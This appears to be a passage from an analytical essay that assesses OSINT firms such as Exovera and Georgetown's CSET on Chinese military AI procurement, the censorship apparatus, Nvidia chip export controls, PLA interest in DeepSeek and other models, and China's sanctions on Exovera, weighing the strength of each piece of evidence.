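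Exovera also counted at least five other Western-trained topologists who had recently returned to China, and as many as eight in Europe working for Chinese organisations. These numbers have to be compared with those for other fields of mathematics. If number theorists and statisticians have been returning at the same rate, then China is recruiting mathematicians in general rather than seeking topologists in particular.

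The case of Lafforgue is stronger, because his employer has a plain commercial interest in AI. He won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, in 2002. According to Exovera, he began talking to Huawei's researchers in 2017, and the company then paid for a two-year project on topos theory. In 2019 it endowed a chair at the Institut des Hautes Études Scientifiques, near Paris, which he was the first to hold. (Exovera says elsewhere that Huawei funded his position for his last five years there, which does not fit its own dates.)

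A topos is a generalised kind of space, described by how information about small regions fits together into information about the whole rather than by points. In 2023, Lafforgue gave a lecture in Beijing on topos theory as mathematics for future AI. The hope is that AI might come to rely more on geometric form and less on statistics. The research programme is real and has a sponsor, but Exovera names no algorithm, product or test result that has come out of it, and reports no link between his work and defence.

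Exovera's web summaries make stronger claims than the articles do. According to the summary of *Western-Trained Topologists Serving China* (2025), Lafforgue's research "directly" supports Huawei's AI work, but the article establishes only that Huawei employs him and is interested in the subject. The same summary also calls Ma's specialities increasingly relevant to AI and national defence.

Theorems in journals are open to every country, but a first-rate mathematician also trains students who may later work on AI or weapons. Exovera makes this point about Ma in passing. This argument is more modest and easier to defend, but it would take years to check, and it applies to almost any good mathematics department.

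### Contracts and requests for bids

In mid-2025 Exovera published its preliminary study of PLA procurement, which examined records for broad trends and telling details. *China's Navigation Warfare Arsenal* (Burgiss, 2025), published in March 2025, shows the company's method more fully. It uses six notices from 2024 to argue that China is giving priority to jamming satellite navigation and to operating without it.

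The notice most closely related to AI is for tests of drone swarms that find their positions by communicating with one another, without satellite signals. The software must handle at least 20 real aircraft and simulate 100. The other notices are for jammers, jamming detectors and test equipment. Two of them, from September and December, describe very similar detection systems, each with a budget of 5.65 million yuan, so they may be one purchase advertised twice. According to the December notice, the equipment is for improving teaching, which suggests that the buyer is a military school. The five notices with prices total about $3.1 million, even if those two are separate purchases. The six notices show that Chinese military buyers want this equipment, but Burgiss selected them, and they are not enough to establish how high a priority it is.

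Two studies from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington use far larger samples. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) examines who wins the PLA's AI-related contracts, and *China’s Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines what the PLA asks for. The centre used language models to help find the relevant records and extract their details, and its researchers checked part of the results by hand.

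| Study | Records | Period | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burgiss | 6 notices of bids and awards | March–December 2024 | Linked records, with an Exovera subscription |
| McFaul and colleagues | 2,857 award notices | January 2023–December 2024 | Detailed method; winners and titles of selected contracts |
| Probasco and colleagues | More than 9,000 requests for bids | January 2023–December 2024 | Method and short quotations; no source notices |

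Georgetown is more open about its method than Exovera, but Probasco and colleagues withheld references to individual notices because the notices are sensitive and no longer online. They invite readers to write to them with questions. Any reader can therefore judge how Georgetown built its sample, but an Exovera subscriber may find it easier to check a single notice.

The contract awards support Exovera's attention to the China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, which developed the Blue Ocean network and won 90 AI-related contracts, more than any other state-owned company. Eleven of the fifteen most successful suppliers were state companies or research institutions with defence ties. Newer firms also matter. Of the 338 suppliers with at least two contracts, 243 reported no state ownership. Together they won 764 contracts, worth about $170,000 on average, compared with $747,000 for state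 companies.

McFaul and colleagues classified firms by how the firms describe themselves, so some of the 243 probably have state ties that they don't advertise. They also excluded from this analysis the suppliers that won only one contract, which were most of the winners. Awards from May to December rose from 1,039 in 2023 to 1,249 in 2024, an increase of 20 per cent, not the 16 per cent that they report.

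The awards with a stated value total $535.5 million over two years, less than Exovera's figure for a single year of fibre-optic cable. The PLA's larger AI projects are probably secret or part of bigger weapons contracts, though it may also be that the PLA spends little on AI.

The requests for bids give the best outside support for Exovera's account of the mesh networks. Probasco and colleagues found one for a shared "tactical cloud" to connect reconnaissance with weapons, and another for controlling more than 80 airborne assets at once over more than 200 miles. Many others are for systems that combine data from different sensors, especially to find ships and submarines. The PLA also wants ways to counteract American space systems, which fits Exovera's work on deceiving satellites. Some requests go well beyond Exovera's reports, such as one for a library of faked video and audio drawing on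 material in at least ten languages.

These are only requests, and most have small budgets and deadlines of three to six months. Probasco and colleagues read this as a sign of experiments and prototypes, and they found no request for a major weapons system. They are more careful than Exovera with ambiguous wording, and point out that the Chinese word for "target" in a notice about space may mean only an object to observe. Because they did not count requests by purpose, their data cannot show which uses the PLA cares about most.

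According to Probasco and colleagues, the PLA sees AI that advises commanders partly as a way to make up for its officers' weaknesses. This agrees with Lim's suggestion about Xi's purges. It also resembles the hope, which Hoffman doubted in 2018, that technology could make up for faults in the institutions using it.

Neither Georgetown study tests Exovera's claims about MBZUAI or the mathematicians, since PLA purchasing records are a poor guide to foreign universities and pure research. The studies do show the risk of inferring military ties from affiliations. Northwestern Polytechnical University won 33 AI-related contracts and hosts a national laboratory for combining data from air, space, ground and sea. McFaul and colleagues found that laboratory in none of the award notices, although its name suggests it would contribute to the networks Exovera describes. It may do secret work or bid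 under the university's name, but its name alone is not evidence that it supplies the PLA.

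## How the work is used in Washington

Much of the two organisations' paid work is private, so outsiders can trace only a few of its uses in Washington. The best-documented example is a study of Chinese censorship that CIRA, Exovera's research arm, wrote under contract for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC). Congress created the commission in 2000 to report each year on how trade with China affects American security and to recommend responses. No comparable example from CACR is known.

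### The censorship report

In *Censorship Practices of the People's Republic of China*, Green, Sprott and six colleagues (2024) set out to explain how Chinese censorship works, why the Party wants it and what it means for the United States. They used "authoritative sources" more loosely than CACR did, to include local budgets, job advertisements and company records as well as leaders' speeches and central plans. They also read technical manuals and interviewed specialists. They admitted they could not measure censorship directly, because nobody knows what people would have written without it. Instead they studied the Party's instructions to censors, the offices that carry them out, and three cases: COVID-19, Party history and the war in Ukraine.

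The system they describe is huge but untidy. Four main Party and state bodies share the work, and private internet companies do most of the daily policing because the law makes them liable for what users post. A county propaganda department has 10 to 50 employees for an average population of half a million, and some offices depend on volunteers. The Party deletes less than outsiders tend to assume and relies more on flooding the internet with harmless or favourable material.

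Automated blocking began in the 1990s with lists of banned sites, which users evaded through proxy servers. Keyword filters came next. Network equipment inspects passing data and, when it finds a banned word, sends both ends a signal to reset the connection, so the page doesn't load. Later filters read text inside images and block some fully encrypted traffic by recognising its usual patterns.

Monitoring is a separate process. Software collects posts around the clock from microblogs, forums and news sites, then sorts and stores them. Human analysts look for signs of discontent, grade their severity and alert the police or other departments if they expect unrest. On commercial platforms, AI has taken over much of the moderators' routine work, such as listening for banned words in voice chats.

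Green and colleagues had thinner evidence for a new generation of AI censorship. They cite two patent applications from 2020 for tools that use computer vision to analyse audio and video, and the refusal of Baidu's chatbot, ERNIE Bot, to discuss Xinjiang, Tibet or Xi's leadership. Anyone can observe the refusals, but a patent application doesn't show that any censor uses the tool. In early 2024 the livestreaming industry still had no satisfactory way to censor broadcasts in real time, though better models may have changed that since. Some recognition software handles only Mandarin, and platforms often take down streams in Cantonese or Uyghur, so this limitation increases censorship.

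The study's summary ends with eight recommendations. The one most relevant to AI is to restrict sales of components and training data for the newest censorship tools, and to publish a list of Chinese companies that support censorship. Many of these tools run on imported graphics processors, although Green and colleagues found only limited evidence that large American firms knowingly supplied censors with specialised equipment. But censors use the same general-purpose processors as other customers, and the recommendation doesn't include a way for exporters to tell them apart. Other proposals are to support satellite internet, which bypasses the ground cables where China filters traffic, and archives that preserve Chinese web pages before censors can change them.

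The commission published the study on 20 February 2024 with a notice that publication did not necessarily mean endorsement. The Washington Times (2024) credited CIRA and cited Frank Miller, an Exovera vice president and co-author of the study. But NTD's *CCP Expands Its Censorship Efforts Across the Globe* called the study a "congressional report" by the commission, which would lead readers to think that a contractor's conclusions were those of Congress's own advisers. Exovera also promoted Nikkei Asia and Newsweek articles about the study. Publication put the recommendations in front of Congress, but that isn't evidence that Congress acted on any of them.

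### The H20 chip

Fifteen months later, Exovera returned to the question of American chips. On 15 April 2025, the Commerce Department announced that exporters would need a licence to sell China the H20, an AI chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with earlier controls. The policy question was whether cutting off such a chip slows Chinese AI or mainly gives the market to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei. *The H20 Problem*, published by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, argued for restriction on the grounds that Chinese firms were using loopholes to acquire powerful American hardware.

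Exovera's *Chinese Views on BIS Licensing Requirements for NVIDIA H20 Chips* (2025) briefly surveys how the Chinese media reacted to the restriction. Most of the articles predicted that it would speed up China's own chip industry, hurt Nvidia and help Huawei. One, on the news site The Paper, cited industry insiders who thought Huawei's Ascend chips could already replace the H20 "to a considerable extent", though it also called the H20 the preferred choice of China's technology giants. Fewer articles stressed that China still depended on foreign chips, including for cars.

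The survey shows fairly well what Chinese readers were being told, but it is poor evidence of whether the restriction would work. Chinese publications have an obvious reason to claim that American controls backfire, since the claim may discourage Washington from imposing more. Exovera also cited a magazine under the *People's Daily* alongside commercial finance websites without discussing how much authority each had. Exovera did not recommend a policy.

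The Trump administration soon changed course and assured Nvidia in July 2025 that it could resume H20 shipments, as Becher recounts in *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China*. According to *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips to China*, the US government attached a 15 per cent fee to the sales, and China then barred the chip from entering the country. That ban is much better evidence of Beijing's priorities than articles on finance websites.

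President Trump went further on 8 December 2025 and announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a considerably more powerful chip. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security then replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review, effective 15 January 2026. The new policy also covers less advanced chips, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Eases Rules on Exports of Chips to China*. Exporters must show, among other things, that the sales won't reduce the supply available to American customers. Nothing connects Exovera's survey with any of these decisions.

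### Official reports and procurement records

The USCC's annual reports reach Congress more directly than a contractor's study does, because the commissioners vote on them. The commissioners say they based the *2025 Annual Report to Congress* (2025) on six public hearings with 50 expert witnesses, government and outside briefings, and their own research. Neither that description nor the introduction mentions CACR or Exovera, though the endnotes may cite them. But the commissioners use the kind of reading that CACR taught. They noticed that China's propaganda about Taiwan had split, with English-language statements playing down an invasion while Chinese-language ones suggested that Taiwan's "provocations" could justify force. They inferred that Beijing might be starting to prepare its own people for war, but said there was no sign of an imminent invasion.

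The next annual report came out on 18 November 2026 with 30 recommendations, according to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026). The topics listed on the web page for USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) include the hardware and software that AI depends on and China's use of data as an economic and military asset. It is unclear whether the report cites either organisation.

Two days later, two committees of the House of Representatives published a joint report on Chinese AI models, announced in the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). The report is mainly about American companies' use of the models, but the committees also used PLA procurement records, which IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes one by one.

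| Notice | What the PLA wanted | Models named |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Models for a military office network | Zhipu's GLM |
| January 2026 | Servers for an "intelligent command information system" | Qwen, DeepSeek |
| May 2026 (request for comments) | Models for writing software and building AI agents without internet access | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi, MiniMax |
| 2 July 2026 | Help with medical records and clinical decisions | DeepSeek or Qwen |
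| 10 July 2026 | A model for a cyber range, where personnel practise attacks on computer systems | DeepSeek |

These notices are good evidence that parts of the PLA want commercial models for a range of jobs, including some ordinary ones. But the committees named no case of the PLA using DeepSeek in an operation, and the notices don't show that the developers helped. Because the models are open-weight, a military contractor can download one and run it on an isolated network without contacting the company that made it. The committees did report that people associated with a PLA cyber-intelligence unit had visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, and they had "moderate confidence" that this indicated a channel between the company and the unit.

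Lawmakers had used procurement records secondhand before. In a December 2025 letter, Republican committee chairmen asked the Pentagon to list DeepSeek as a Chinese military company. To support the request, the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar, Crawford Lead Letter Asking Pentagon to List DeepSeek, Gotion* (2025) cites a State Department official who had told Reuters that DeepSeek "willingly" supported China's military and appeared in more than 150 procurement records for the PLA and other bodies. A count of records can't establish that DeepSeek's support was willing, though the official may have had other evidence.

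Before the House report appeared, the Department of Homeland Security had barred DeepSeek from federal civilian computer systems. The House Select Committee on China announced the order on 19 October in *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). The chairmen now want to extend federal restrictions to other Chinese models and let buyers find out which model a product uses.

In the foreword to the report, the chairmen of the Select Committee and the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) list as their evidence company documents, classified briefings, meetings with AI developers and academics, and public and government research. They name neither CACR nor Exovera, so any citation of them would be in the notes. The chairmen also rely on Chinese policy texts, quoting a State Council call for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence" and researchers at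 a state academy who wrote of cheap exports that bind users to Chinese technology. They do not mention that the researchers' view carries less authority than the State Council's call, which is government policy.

### China's sanctions on Exovera

China sanctioned Exovera on 18 September 2024, seven months after the censorship study. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Decision on Taking Countermeasures Against U.S. Military Companies* (2024) freezes nine companies' property in China and forbids Chinese organisations and individuals to do business with them. The ministry's stated reason was an American arms sale to Taiwan. It does not mention Exovera's research or explain what part a data company had in the sale. Exovera may have been included because its parent is a defence contractor. Its research may also have been a factor, but the timing alone is weak evidence for that.

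In December 2023 Beijing also sanctioned Kharon, an American data firm that traces business links to Xinjiang. A Kharon executive told Axios for *China fires back at U.S. sanctions* (2023) that the measures were "largely symbolic", since the firm had no operations in China and used only public sources. Global Trade Alert's *China* entry on the measures gives no end date. AP (2024) similarly reported that Chinese sanctions over Taiwan generally have little effect on American defence companies, which don't sell arms to China. Exovera could be more exposed than an arms maker if it needs to buy data from Chinese suppliers, though no such purchases are known.

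### Commercial interest and open sources

Exovera and its competitors earn money when customers worry about China. Axios' *China data brokers find opportunity amid growing restrictions* (2023) reported that open-source intelligence firms saw a business opportunity in rising demand for Chinese data. Such firms have a reason to exaggerate, or to choose subjects that sound threatening. Their customers are not neutral either. In *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷* (2026), the nationalist Chinese website 观察者网 (Guancha) quoted Denis Simon, who has long studied Chinese technology, as saying that Beijing regards the USCC as a participant in policy rather than an impartial fact-finder.

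The censorship study gives this objection limited support. Two of its recommendations would suit Exovera's business. One is more cooperation with private companies against disinformation. The other is a public list of censorship suppliers, including their subsidiaries and shell companies, and tracing such companies is a service Exovera sells. But the study also dwells on understaffed county offices and loosely enforced rules on software that evades censorship, which a firm bent on alarming its customer would be unlikely to do. The exaggeration is easier to find in the free material, such as the web summaries about mathematicians.

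The same suspicion applies to talk of an AI race, which can be profitable for companies much larger than Exovera. The House committees consulted American AI developers, whose products compete with the Chinese models under investigation, and the first group of recommendations in the committees' report is headed "Build the American Alternative". One American developer supplied the finding that Zhipu's newest model could build complete cyberattack tools on its own. That developer had an interest in the answer, but the finding does not rest on its word alone, because the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency, also judged the model the most capable open-weight release to date for cyber work.

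Companies can also profit from reassuring claims. The argument in Exovera's H20 survey that restrictions mostly help Huawei suits Nvidia, which wants to sell chips in China. The government has also used national security to justify both halting chip sales and allowing them. A commercial motive is a good reason to check a claim, but it is not evidence of which direction the claim is wrong in.

Defenders of open-source work reply that anyone can check it. Readers can largely do so with the censorship study, whose list of sources takes up about a third of its 116 pages. They cannot do the same with the H20 survey, because Exovera wrote "Sources are withheld" and invited readers to ask for the list through a link to its sales department. Exovera also often links to documents behind its own subscription, which makes its work harder to check. The censorship study may be better documented because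 its customer was a public commission, which has good reason to insist on references. Non-commercial researchers can be hard to check as well, as when Georgetown withheld individual notices.

The other defence is that Chinese secrecy leaves few alternatives. Recorded Future (2023), which sells threat analysis, wrote that the PLA can easily gather data from open Western societies, while Western militaries face a closed environment in China. Green and colleagues found that China was restricting foreign access to company records, economic data and scholarly material. Both are interested parties, but the loss of access is well documented. The loss also makes the copies that data companies already hold more valuable.

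Congress depends less on such companies than the argument implies, because it can get classified briefings and ask American firms for documents. Open-weight models are another alternative, because anyone with enough computing power can download and test them. Testing can establish what a model does, but not which PLA unit wants it or why. Procurement records are still among the few public sources for that information.
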